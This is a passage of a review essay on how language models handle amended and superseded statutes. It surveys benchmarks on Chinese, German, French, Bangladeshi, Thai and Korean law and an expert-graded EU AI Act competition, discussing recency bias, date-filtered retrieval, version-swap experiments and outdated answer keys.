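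Recency bias can also be severe without search. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half applied the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, and half applied the older statutes it replaced. Nine models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the provisions that governed the case. The score was the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named. In samples of 100 cases of each kind, every model scored above 70% under the new law and below 25% under the old. Between 69% and 94% of their errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied.

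These models did know the old statutes. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also did well on general questions about when the new Code applies to earlier events. Huang and colleagues also tested a short reminder to consider when the events happened, which named no statute and gave no rule for choosing one. It raised Gemini-3.1-Pro from around 14% to nearly 50% on the old-law cases, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort from 24% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

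In the Vietnamese study of merged provinces, by contrast, models kept giving the old answer. These results could both be explained if a model defaults to whichever version dominates its training text. The Civil Code had been law for about five years when Huang's team tested models on it, while Vietnam's reform was much more recent. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a model trained in 2030 will tend to apply the amended Article 4 even to a dispute about staff training in spring 2026.

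### How well the German figures hold up

Every German question contains an explicit date, and as-of filtering depends on that date. Real users often leave the date out or write "last spring". They may also describe events on both sides of an amendment, and then someone has to decide which event determines the applicable law. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to date filters in general, arguing that a filter can fetch the law for a given day but that finding the legally decisive day is often the hard part. The scores of 83% to 87% are therefore closer to a best case than to what a chatbot would achieve with ordinary questions.

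The closed-book prompt also instructed the models to answer solely from the legal texts provided, and to return a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient, even though this setting provided no texts. Read literally, the instruction required a refusal every time. Claude Sonnet 3.7's 22 refusals may therefore reflect following the instruction as much as uncertainty about the law, and the prompt may have lowered closed-book scores in general. It can't explain why ChatGPT-5.1 answered all 115 questions, since the instruction favored refusing.

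Gemini models both wrote the questions and judged the answers. No Gemini model was among those tested, so the judge could not favour its own answers, but the question writer and the judge could make the same mistakes about German law. Cymbler and colleagues also object that an LLM judge has the same bias towards a particular version of the law as the models it grades. The judge in the German experiment was partly protected against this because it compared each answer with a reference that the legal reviewers had approved. A legal expert also graded 192 of the answers independently. Agreement with the judge was good overall, with a kappa of 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). It was lower for closed-book and web answers, at 0.59 to 0.64, so the figures for those settings are less certain.

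ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 are old models. The training data of newer models probably includes the 2025 tenancy rule, and these models may well search better. The closed-book result still matters because every model has a training cutoff and legislatures keep amending statutes after it. The web-search scores are more outdated, and quoting 47% or 63% as the accuracy of a current chatbot would be a mistake.

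The evidence for the main claim also has a gap. The filtered systems differed from web search both in using a clean collection of statutes and in selecting versions by date. To separate the two effects, Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of questions. They report a "substantial drop in accuracy" but not its size.

The French test by Cymbler and colleagues fills much of this gap without using an LLM judge. They collected 32,436 dated versions of articles from French tax law and wrote 209 questions about figures that had changed, such as an old threshold or allowance. A program checked whether each answer contained the right article number and the right figure. Eleven models averaged 3.0% correct from memory and 2.7% when they received the current text of the correct article. They averaged 98.3% when the system searched all the versions and selected by date.

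The two low scores are largely a result of the experiment's design, as the authors say. They dropped every question that any of the models could answer from memory in four attempts, and nearly every question whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% score is more informative. It shows that a system with dated versions of the law can nearly always pick the right one when the question gives a date, at least for looking up a figure. Most of the questions also mentioned the article number, which made the search easier. Applying a rule to a tenant or an auditor is harder than looking up a figure, which probably explains why the German scores are lower.

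Someone also has to supply the dated versions, and Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on buzer.de, a privately run site. Having a model reconstruct the versions from the amendments would be risky, because even a small error in a statute can change a deadline. Prior, Hof and colleagues tested this on 908 pairs of German laws and amendments in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*. The resulting texts were 93% to 99% similar to the correct ones but matched them exactly for only 50.3% of single amendments and 20.51% of chains of amendments.

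### Naming the version in force: Chinese statutes

The German questions test several skills at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill failed. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of versions and dates separately. Three of its nine tasks on Chinese law, with 452 to 485 questions each, cover only the history of statutes. The first gives a version, such as the 2009 amendment of the Arbitration Law, and asks when it took effect. The second gives a date and asks which version was in force. The third gives both and asks whether they match. Eight models answered without access to documents.

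Gemini-3-Flash did best at identifying the date of a given version of the law, scoring 88%. Models did much worse at identifying which version was in force on a given date, and none scored above 61%. Users need the second skill because they know when something happened but not which amendment governed it.

Letting the models reason before answering raised scores a lot on one of the two remaining tasks and barely changed them on the other. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 rose from 67% to 91% and Gemini-3-Flash from 64% to 93%. On naming the version, GPT-5.4 fell from 60% to 59% and Gemini-3-Flash gained one point. Reasoning seems to help a model check a version it is given, but not recall one on its own.

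Some of these errors are less serious than they look. On average, 85% of the failures to name the correct version had the right statute but a wrong or missing version label. GPT-5.4 most often left the label out, which the benchmark treats as citing the original law. A lawyer might read the same answer as merely imprecise. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 left the label out less often, but the share of these errors with invented labels rose from 8% to 19%. That is arguably worse for a reader, since a made-up amendment looks like a precise citation.

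### Reading formally amended rules: customs law in Bangladesh

Sobhani and colleagues also tested recall, but their study is more useful for showing how models perform once they have the documents. They collected 644 official customs documents from 1969 to 2025. Most mix Bangla and English, and nearly all give dates in two calendars. The published sample questions are in English, so the study tests how well models read mixed-language law more than how well they answer users in several languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the 3,050 questions, and two customs experts corrected or replaced the faulty ones.

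Nine models answered from memory, then with ten passages retrieved by a search with no date filter, and then with the correct documents in the prompt. Three LLM judges graded the free-text answers. If the reference answer contained a single date and the model got it wrong, the model's answer scored zero, however well it described the rule. Averaged over the eight types of question, GPT-5.2 scored 35% from memory, 57% with retrieval and 68% with the correct documents, the highest score of any model.

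Scores depended on how the question expressed time. When a question described a situation at stated dates and asked which rule applied, GPT-5.2 reached 75% with the correct documents. Other questions gave a starting date and asked what had changed after an interval, such as "nine years later". On these, the best score was 12% from memory, 48% with retrieval and 68% with the correct documents.

All nine models made the same error about the duty-free baggage allowance for airline crew, which was $100, rose to $300 in 2016 and fell to $150 in 2025. From memory, they put the amounts in rising order ($100, $150, $300). With the documents, eight got the order right. In several other examples, models also answered as if limits only go up. AI rules don't always move in one direction either, since the AI Omnibus softened the literacy duty instead of tightening it.

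Across all models, the answers to 29% of the questions stayed wrong even with the correct documents in the prompt. The models' tendency to rely on memory over the official text, which Sobhani and colleagues stress, seems to explain little of this. When the models had documents, only 4% to 5% of wrong answers involved overriding them from memory or giving a date that contradicted them. Plain factual errors remained the largest category, at half of wrong answers or slightly more.

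The scores from memory call for some caution. The authors say they chose models whose training covered the whole collection, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash have stated training cutoffs of January 2025, and some answers depend on rules from June 2025. Gemini-3.5-Flash was also both one of the models tested and one of the three judges.

### From these statutes to AI law

In the German, Chinese and Bangladeshi studies, models were unreliable when they had to recall which version of a rule applied on a given date. In the German and Bangladeshi studies, supplying the official text helped a great deal but still left a sizeable share of errors. Because this unreliability appeared across three legal systems and more than a dozen models, AI law is unlikely to be an exception. A closed-book model with a cutoff in early 2026 will most likely give the CV-screening company a compliance deadline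 of 2 August 2026, probably without a warning.

The percentages themselves do not apply to the AI Act. Prior and colleagues picked sections at random to avoid the famous ones, whereas thousands of web pages discuss the Act's main deadlines. Models may therefore do better on those deadlines than on German tenancy law, but they may do no better on details such as the exemption for systems already on the market.

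As-of filtering would suit questions like the one about staff training in spring 2026, where the old and new wording of Article 4 each have a clear period of validity. It is less suited to questions about when a duty starts, because it selects text that is in force, and the AI Act's high-risk duties have been in force since 2024 without being applicable. A system that retrieves the current article on technical documentation has the right version but will still mislead the company unless it also retrieves Article 113, which contains the dates. The closest comparison in the German test is a group of 84 questions that combine several provisions. With filtering, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on these almost as often as on the simpler ones, but its share of answers with perfect reasoning fell from about 50% to between 29% and 37%.

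A richer database could record the missing dates. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points to LegalRuleML, a format for encoding statutes that stores when a rule is in force separately from when it applies. Cymbler and colleagues include French tax provisions that take effect as late as 2031 and describe the error of applying such a provision too early, but their 209 questions do not test for this error.

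Pending changes and court orders are even harder to handle. In early July 2026, a filter set to that day's date would have excluded the AI Omnibus, which both institutions had adopted but which was not yet in force, so the company would have heard only about the August deadline. On 28 April 2026, the day after a judge blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI Act, the same kind of filter would have returned the statute with its start date of 30 June, because the order did not change its text.

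## Experiments that give a model the wrong version of the law

When a model gets a question about an amended statute wrong, the cause may be outdated memory, a poor search or weak legal reasoning. Researchers can isolate the effect of the text by asking the same question, giving the model the right sections of the law and changing only the version. The French tax test did this for single figures such as thresholds. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) did it for Thai court cases, where an answer has to apply the law to a set of facts. Other recent tests change the rule itself and check whether the model's conclusion also changes. None of these experiments uses AI law.

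### Thai cases with two versions of each section

Akarajaradwong and colleagues first measured how often the law changes after a judgment. They compared the sections cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the statute book as of 1 September 2026. Half of the decisions, and 67% of those from the Supreme Court, cite at least one section that has since changed or disappeared.

The 1,670 test items come from decisions that three courts issued between 1949 and 2026. Claude Fable 5 extracted the facts, the legal questions and the court's reasoning from each ruling, and human annotators checked every item against the original. The reference answers are in the court's own words. Each item also includes every section of law the court relied on, both as it stood on the day of the decision and as it stands today.

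Thirteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered every item three times in each of five settings:

- from memory, with only the question and the date of the decision
- with the current text of the court's sections in the prompt
- with the text in force on the decision date in the prompt
- with a search tool over current statutes
- with a search tool over the statutes in force on the decision date

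The grades follow the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. An answer that reaches the court's verdict can earn up to 10 points, depending on its reasoning, while an answer with the wrong verdict can earn at most 4. Three LLM judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, graded each answer, and the median was the final grade.

### What the wrong text costs

The table shows how many points the models lost on average when they read the current text instead of the text in force on the decision date.

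| What happened to the law after the decision | Items | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Across all 759 amended items, the average loss was 0.25 points, and all of it came from items where the amendment changed the rule the question depended on. The models lost nothing on the rest. For instance, one amendment to the divorce rules replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse", but a court would divide two plots of land in half under either text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write in one place that they sorted the amendments into these two groups by hand and in another that the judge did it.

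The 0.79 points for repealed law measure a different problem, because a repealed section has no current text and the models had to answer with part of the law missing from the prompt. For comparison, giving the models the court's sections instead of no sections raised their scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

These losses look small compared with the near-total failure on the French test, largely because nearly all the questions Cymbler and colleagues kept had answers that were missing from the current text. A Thai case may depend on several sections, only one of which has changed, and the change may not affect the outcome. The models agreed with the court in 57.6% of answers when given the current text of amended law, and in 59.2% when given the right version. Most of the loss was in the reasoning. Among answers that agreed with the court, the average score was 4.83 with the current text and 5.12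 with the right version.

An employer who reaches the right conclusion from the wrong rule may not notice any harm until the facts change slightly and the correct rule leads to a different conclusion.

Stronger models lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the thirteen, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while the weakest, OpenThaiGPT 8B, lost 0.09 and 0.48. Akarajaradwong and colleagues say this is because good models build their answers on the text they receive, and they expect the loss to grow as models improve. That is plausible, but they did not run the swap on any leading commercial models. A model that knows Thai law well might notice that a text is newer than the case, or remember the older version.

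The experiment also uses the date of the judgment to decide which version of the law applies. As Huang and colleagues point out, courts generally apply the law in force at the time of the relevant events. If the legislature changed a section between the events and the judgment, the text treated as correct may be the wrong version. Such errors would reduce the measured difference between the two settings, so the true loss may be somewhat larger.

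### The right section number with the wrong rule

In one Thai case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not include siblings among the relatives who could inherit the money. A 2015 amendment added siblings and grandparents when no closer relative exists. A model given the 2015 text awarded the sister the money, but the same model refused the claim, as the court had, when given the text in force in 2014.

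Both answers cite Section 77 quater, so a grader who checks only the section number would mark both as correct. Many legal tests do something similar with a citation score called F1:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's citations that the court also relied on, and R is the share of the court's sections that the model cited. If each answer cites only Section 77 quater and the court relied on nothing else, both answers get the maximum score of 1. On the 428 items where the rule had changed, reading the current text lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points on the bar examiners' scale but lowered F1 by only 0.04.

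F1 does reflect repeals. Muse Glimmer's score over all items fell from 0.88 to 0.74 with the current text, and most of that drop must come from sections that were no longer in the prompt. But F1 does not reflect amendments, which leave the section number in place.

The same thing can happen with AI law. A chatbot that cites Article 113 of the AI Act for a high-risk deadline of 2 August 2026 has found the right article but used a version that stopped being law in July. A reader who checks only that Article 113 covers dates of application would miss the error.

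Nor can a reader judge the danger by how much of the text has changed. Thailand's Bankruptcy Act used to protect good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections", 114 and 115. In 1999 the legislature replaced those words with "Section 115", and buyers in cases under Section 114 lost their protection. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the size of each edit by comparing the sets of three-character sequences in the old and new texts:

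d = 1 − (sequences in both texts) / (sequences in either text)

The distance between two texts ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Rule changes lowered the models' scores by 0.54 points when the edit was larger than the median and by 0.21 when it was smaller. Edits to the wording alone barely lowered scores at any size. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties mainly changed dates, so software that looks for heavily rewritten articles could easily miss it.

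### What search recovers

When the thirteen models had to find the law themselves, they scored higher with a search tool limited to the statutes in force on the decision date than with a search of current statutes. The difference was 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The models gained more from receiving the right text directly, because the searches often failed. The date-limited search found the sections the court used 48% of the time, and the search of current law found them 40% of the time.

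Akarajaradwong and colleagues also run a public leaderboard where 33 models, including leading commercial ones, answer 500 of the items. They keep these items secret so that developers can't train on them. With the date-limited search tool, 27 models scored 0.21 to 2.60 points higher than they did from memory, while six small open-weight models scored 0.08 to 0.31 points lower. Of those six, four never used the tool, one used it on about a third of the items, and one searched regularly but could not make use of what it found.

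Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score with search, 7.78 out of 10, or "good" on the bar examiners' scale. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39. From memory alone, Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 and invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. The closed-book failures in German, French and Chinese law therefore don't show that every model lacks knowledge of older statutes.

That 7.40 calls for some caution, however. The cases come from published rulings, so a large model may have read some of them in training even if the test questions were kept secret. A related model, Claude Fable 5, prepared the questions, and each of the three judges comes from a company with models near the top of the table. The commercial models also answered each item only once. None of this affects the swap experiment much, since it compares each model with itself.

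### Do models follow a changed rule?

The Thai experiment uses real amendments, so a model may already know one or both versions. Researchers can avoid this by inventing the amendment. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems that predict the outcome of a court case from its facts. It divided each legal provision into components, such as the actor, the act, the conditions and the sentence. It then used 31 types of revision, which widened or narrowed the scope, added or removed a condition, or changed the sentence.

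No court has applied these invented rules, so there are no judgments to use as correct answers. Han and colleagues instead specified how each revision should affect the prediction. The prediction should change if the revision removes the defendant's conduct from the scope of an offence, and stay the same if the revision has no bearing on the case.

The systems did well when the prediction was supposed to stay the same and poorly when it was supposed to change. The first result means little, because a system that ignored all revisions would also pass those tests. Language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision changed the sentence. All the systems did worse when a revision was implied rather than stated outright, so Han and colleagues suspect that the systems match keywords.

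*LawShift* shows that models' predictions failed to follow the new text of a law, but it does not establish why. It is sometimes cited as proof that models fall back on old law from their training, and *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, summarises it that way. A model that matches keywords would also miss the effect of a revision, even if it remembered nothing about the old rule.

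A newer benchmark, *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), applies the same idea to environmental penalties. It uses GPT-5.5 to rewrite the provision applied in a real case, for example by changing the range of fines, and presents the same facts under both versions. The model being tested must decide whether the change affects the penalty.

The Korean benchmark *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested timing more directly. It gave models a summary of a judgment and an explicit description of how the law later changed. The models had to choose, from four options, when the act and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach the same result. In one question, a court had convicted a doctor of performing an abortion, and the Constitutional Court later struck down the abortion provisions with retroactive effect. The conviction is possible only if both the act and the trial came before the dates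 that the ruling affects.

The table gives the share of correct answers to the 100 timing questions. Guessing would get 25%.

| Model | When the old rule governs | When the new rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal reasoning | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low reasoning | 72% | 82% |
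| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 6% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 48% | 58% |

Scores far below 25% can't come from guessing. With little or no reasoning, most of these models systematically chose a time when the new rule applied. This matches the preference for newer law that Huang and colleagues found in Chinese judgments, but the effect of reasoning differs. On the Chinese cases governed by old law, more reasoning did not consistently help Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini-3.1-Pro. This is probably because the Korean questions include the fact that the law has changed and are about dates, whereas models given the Chinese cases had to identify the problem themselves. If so, it could help a user with a question about staff training in spring 2026 to mention that the AI Omnibus changed the rule in July.

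Only 8 of the 100 Korean timing questions involve an amended statute. Another 44 involve a constitutional ruling that changed the law, and 48 involve a court that changed its precedent. The results are therefore more relevant to situations like Colorado's, where a judge blocked a law whose text stayed the same, than to amendments like the AI Omnibus. The models tested were also fairly old by late 2026.

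In another part of the Korean test, models received a legal question with one or more provisions and had to say which further provision they needed, if any. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort was right 97% of the time when nothing was missing, but only 65% of the time when it had only some of the provisions it needed. With minimal reasoning, it did slightly better on the incomplete sets, at 72%. Jung and colleagues suggest that models fill the gap from memory and stop looking. These percentages are rough because the 279 questions are variations on 22 legal consultations. A search that finds a duty in the AI Act but not its start date also leaves a model with only some of the provisions it needs.

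### Most legal benchmarks leave out the version

Developers and buyers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference answers. If the law changes after researchers write the answers, the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions to see whether anyone could detect this. In 44 of them, the reference answers cite statutes, at least in part. Only ten date every item, nine identify the version of the statute, and ten state clearly when the statute text was collected.

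They conclude that none of the 53 tests grades a model on which version of the law it uses. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the Chinese test by Huang and colleagues and the German one by Prior and colleagues are on the list and do grade this. The conclusion is safer for older and more widely used tests.

Cymbler and colleagues describe LegalBench, published in 2023, as 162 mostly undated tasks on American legal reasoning, such as applying rules and spotting legal issues. A Thai team's audit found that LegalBench cites statutes and gives dates for some items, but does not record the version of a statute or the date of its legal text.

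An amendment to the law doesn't change the answer to a question that includes the rule to apply or asks what a contract clause means. But if the model has to recall the rule from memory, an amendment can make the reference answer wrong, and the error won't be visible in the dataset. A high LegalBench score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can work with a rule it has been given, but very weak evidence that it knows the current deadlines under the AI Act. None of these studies measured how many of LegalBench's answers are out of date.

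Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted the outdated citations in their earlier benchmark, NitiBench. Its 3,729 questions on the Thai Civil and Commercial Code used the statute text of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations no longer matched the law. One of these outdated citations concerns the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand changed in its marriage equality act.

An error rate of 2.3% hardly matters when models score 50%, but it does when the best ones are a point or two apart. If every outdated citation made the answer key wrong for one question, a model that has learned the new law would lose 2.3 points that a model still applying the old law would keep. The test would then rank the less reliable model higher. The real distortion is probably smaller, since many amendments change only the wording.

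AI law has also changed much faster than a civil code does, and the next section discusses a benchmark on the EU AI Act that is already partly out of date.

### Building a test that expires visibly

Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose a remedy that is mostly careful record-keeping. Each question should have a date, and each reference answer should name the version of the law it relies on. The benchmark should store the text of that version next to the current text and state when the current text was last checked.

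A question about the CV-screening company could be stored with the date 1 March 2026, the answer "2 August 2026" and a copy of Article 113 as it stood that day. On 27 July, a program comparing the stored article with the current one would have flagged the question. Someone would then have had to decide whether the amendment changed the answer, because the program cannot distinguish a new rule from a rewording of the old one. In this case the amendment did change the answer. The original question would remain valid for its date, and a second question, dated after 27 July, could have the answer "2 December 2027".

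Comparing texts would not catch a court order like the one against Colorado's first AI law, so a benchmark on AI law would need to record each rule's status as well as its text.

There are easier ways to keep a test valid, but each has a drawback. Tests with invented amendments never go out of date because they supply their own law, but they can't measure whether a model knows the real law or can find it. Other tests use only recent material. The tax questions in the earlier Thai benchmark come only from rulings issued since 2021 that match the latest tax code. After two years, none of their citations were out of date, but there were only 50 questions.

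A public test can also lose its value if developers train models on it. The Thai team therefore kept 500 items secret and released 498 similar ones. For the thirteen models in the swap experiment, scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.16 points. A future model that does much better on the public set was probably trained on it.

The new benchmark, though, falls short of a standard that Akarajaradwong and colleagues set themselves. They argue that a fair test must release its whole collection of dated statutes, since otherwise nobody can repeat the experiments or check the answers. They have published both versions of the sections cited in the 498 public items, but not the full collection or the search tool. Outsiders can repeat the swap on those items, but they can't check the results of the experiments that used search.

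## Expert-graded questions about the EU AI Act

Between May and August 2026, the German regulatory consultancy regenold ran a competition in which eight AI systems answered 110 open questions about the EU AI Act. The competition provides the most direct evidence so far because the questions concern AI law and the consultancy's staff specified what a correct answer must contain. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) report in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* that the best systems got about nine in ten answers completely right and the worst about six in ten.

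The answer key follows the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, when the AI Omnibus was still a proposal. The scores show how well a system reads that version of the law, but they give very little evidence of whether it notices that the law has changed.

### How the grading works

One of the harder questions describes a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government. It licenses an AI system from a vendor, trains it further on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Which parts of the Act should it read, and does it need a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights? A complete answer has to meet four criteria:

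- It points to Article 6 and point 2 of Annex III, which settle whether the system is high-risk.
- It points to Article 25(1), which settles whether the contractor now counts as the system's provider, the party legally responsible for making it.
- It points to Articles 16 and 26, which contain the duties of providers and of deployers, the organisations that use a system.
- It says that the impact assessment does not apply to uses under point 2 of Annex III.

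An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, marks each criterion as pass or fail. The benchmark turns these marks into two scores:

loose correctness = 100 · (criteria met, over all questions) / (criteria, over all questions)

strict correctness = 100 · (questions with every criterion met) / (questions)

Pharos Labs, one of the companies in the competition, left out Article 26 and the deployers' duties. If the rest of its answer was right, it met three of the four criteria, for a loose score of 75% and a strict score of 0% on this question. An easy question from the same set, on how the Act defines "risk", has a single criterion (the combination of the probability and the severity of harm). If the system gets that one right, its loose score over the two questions is 80% (four of five criteria) and its strict score is 50% (one of two questions).

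The strict score is more useful to a company that has to comply with the Act, because the company may breach a duty that an answer leaves out. But an answer is also more likely to fail the strict test when the question has more criteria. Averaged over all the systems, answers failed on 31% of the questions the annotator labelled hard, against 16% to 17% of the others. The hard questions had 3.7 criteria on average and the easy ones 1.8, and once Virgolin and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

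A separate program counts how many of the expected articles the system cited. It first compares only the article or annex number, then the paragraph as well. If the answer key expects Article 25(1), citing "Article 25" passes the first check but fails the second.

One annotator wrote the questions and grading criteria, and a second person reviewed them. The paper calls the benchmark "expert-curated" but does not describe either person's legal training. For some questions, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a first draft from a random passage of the Act, which the annotator then corrected or discarded. The annotator could also test draft criteria on answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a model with built-in search, and reword any that failed a good answer because of its phrasing. This probably made the criteria fairer, but it may also have tailored them slightly to how those models write.

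A human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. In about half of these cases, the judge had failed an answer or given different verdicts across repeated runs. The agreement is good evidence that the judge applied the criteria as written. It doesn't show whether the criteria state the law correctly, and the judge was instructed never to question them.

### What the eight systems scored

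Regenold invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five took part. The five contestants saw three sample questions in advance but none of the 110 test questions. Contestants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and the two with the lowest overall scores did so. Developers who doubted their product had little reason to enter, so the average compliance assistant on the market may well be worse than these five.

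Virgolin and colleagues compared them with three general-purpose systems. The first was GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's web search tool. The second was GPT-5.5 with a very simple form of RAG, which split the official text of the Act into pieces and gave the model the five that best matched each question. The third was an older model with built-in search, from a large American company that the paper does not name.

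The table gives strict correctness in both of the competition's modes, and the share of expected references that each system found in easy mode.

| System | Strict, easy mode | Strict, hard mode | Right article | Right paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with RAG | 89.4% | 89.1% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
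| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Older model with built-in search | 70.9% | 76.7% | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 87.5% | 66.0% |

The top four are effectively tied in easy mode. Each question is worth 0.9 points, so the gap between 90.3% and 89.1% is about one question. Treating the 110 questions as a sample of what users might ask gives a score of 89% a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

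The paper's main finding is that only two of the five specialist systems, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all three general-purpose ones on an overall score, which is the geometric mean of eight measures, including brevity and speed. Calculated from the published figures, that score in easy mode is about 92 for Pharos Labs and about 84 for GPT-5.5 with RAG. Nearly all of that lead comes from shorter answers and fewer unnecessary references. The two are level on strict correctness, and in hard mode GPT-5.5 with RAG scored higher than every specialist. A company that buys one of the better specialist tools is therefore mainly paying for more concise answers, and a poor choice could leave it with a tool that gets more than a third of its answers wrong or incomplete.

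All eight systems found the right article more often than the right paragraph. The difference was small for the best systems and almost 30 points for the older search model. Answers about the AI Act often depend on the paragraph. Article 111, for instance, contains both the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market and the special deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Correct references were only weakly correlated with correct answers (0.18).

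An answer's tone did not help show whether it was correct. The judge also assessed whether each answer was professional and clear, and 99.2% of these judgments were positive. The university lab's system got fewer than two-thirds of its answers fully right, but it passed this check 97% of the time in easy mode and every time in hard mode.

### Whether pushing back helps

In easy mode, the user only asks the question. In hard mode, the system first receives a scripted conversation of nine questions and answers about the Act, then the real question. After it replies, the user objects that the answer may contain hallucinations, asks it to think again and repeats the question, and only the second answer counts.

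Virgolin and colleagues expected this to lower scores, because language models often give in to a user who disagrees with them. GPT-5.5 with web search did lose more than four points, or about five questions, and Ansvar AI lost three points. But the older search model gained almost six points and the anonymous company's system gained nearly five, apparently because systems with poor first answers got a second chance. Average strict correctness across all eight systems was 81.7% in easy mode and 81.4% in hard mode.

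The user objected to every answer, good or bad, and always after the long conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objection from the effect of the conversation's length. It does suggest that asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a weak check on a legal answer, because the user can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction or a new mistake.

### Is "not necessarily" a wrong answer?

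Systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system is high-risk if it is used to structure or deduplicate information for a purpose listed in Annex III. The judge graded each of the 16 answers (eight systems in two modes) three times, and 45 of the 48 grades were fails. Under the grading criterion, an answer must be a clear no to pass, and "not necessarily" is explicitly a fail. A similar question about systems that detect patterns in past decisions has the same criterion, and 43 of its 48 grades were fails.

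Whether these marks are fair depends on Article 6. Its second paragraph makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk. The third paragraph then exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, provided that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
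- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The paragraph ends with an exception to the exemption. A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability or performance at work.

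There is a good case for the annotator's "no". The examples of narrow procedural tasks in the Act's preamble include turning unstructured data into structured data and finding duplicates among a large number of applications. Someone who asks about exactly these activities will usually have an exempt system.

But the question leaves out what else the system does. The CV-screening company might sell one tool that deletes duplicate applications and another that copies details from CVs into a table and estimates how reliable each applicant is. Both structure or deduplicate information for recruitment. The first is probably exempt, but the second is high-risk whatever else it does, because it profiles applicants. "Not necessarily" is therefore correct for both tools, while a flat "no" would be wrong for the second. The hedge is even easier to defend for the question about patterns in past decisions,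 because that exemption depends on human review, which the question doesn't mention.

A flat "no" could also lead the company to think it has no obligations. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and must register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties and left Article 6(3) unchanged.

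The hedged answer is therefore more legally accurate than the criterion, as long as it explains what the result depends on. A better answer would be "usually not, unless it profiles people", followed by the duty to document and register. A bare "not necessarily" gives the company no new information, and the paper prints only those two words of Pharos Labs' answers. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. Their own script for hard mode includes the question of whether every Annex III system is automatically high-risk. The scripted assistant says no and then mentions the exception for profiling, which is the kind of qualification the key leaves out.

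Accepting the hedge would not change the ranking much, because nearly every system failed both questions. In easy mode, Pharos Labs would rise from 98 fully correct answers (89.1%) to at most 100 (90.9%).

Hedging doesn't always make a legal answer better. In another question, a company uses a powerful language model to estimate whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email, and asks whether it must keep logs. In hard mode, GPT-5.5 with RAG replied that this would not normally be high-risk unless it fell within a high-risk category. Annex III has no category for checking payment emails, so the condition adds nothing and leaves the company with unnecessary doubt. The judge was right to mark this down.

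### Other disputed marks, and some clear mistakes

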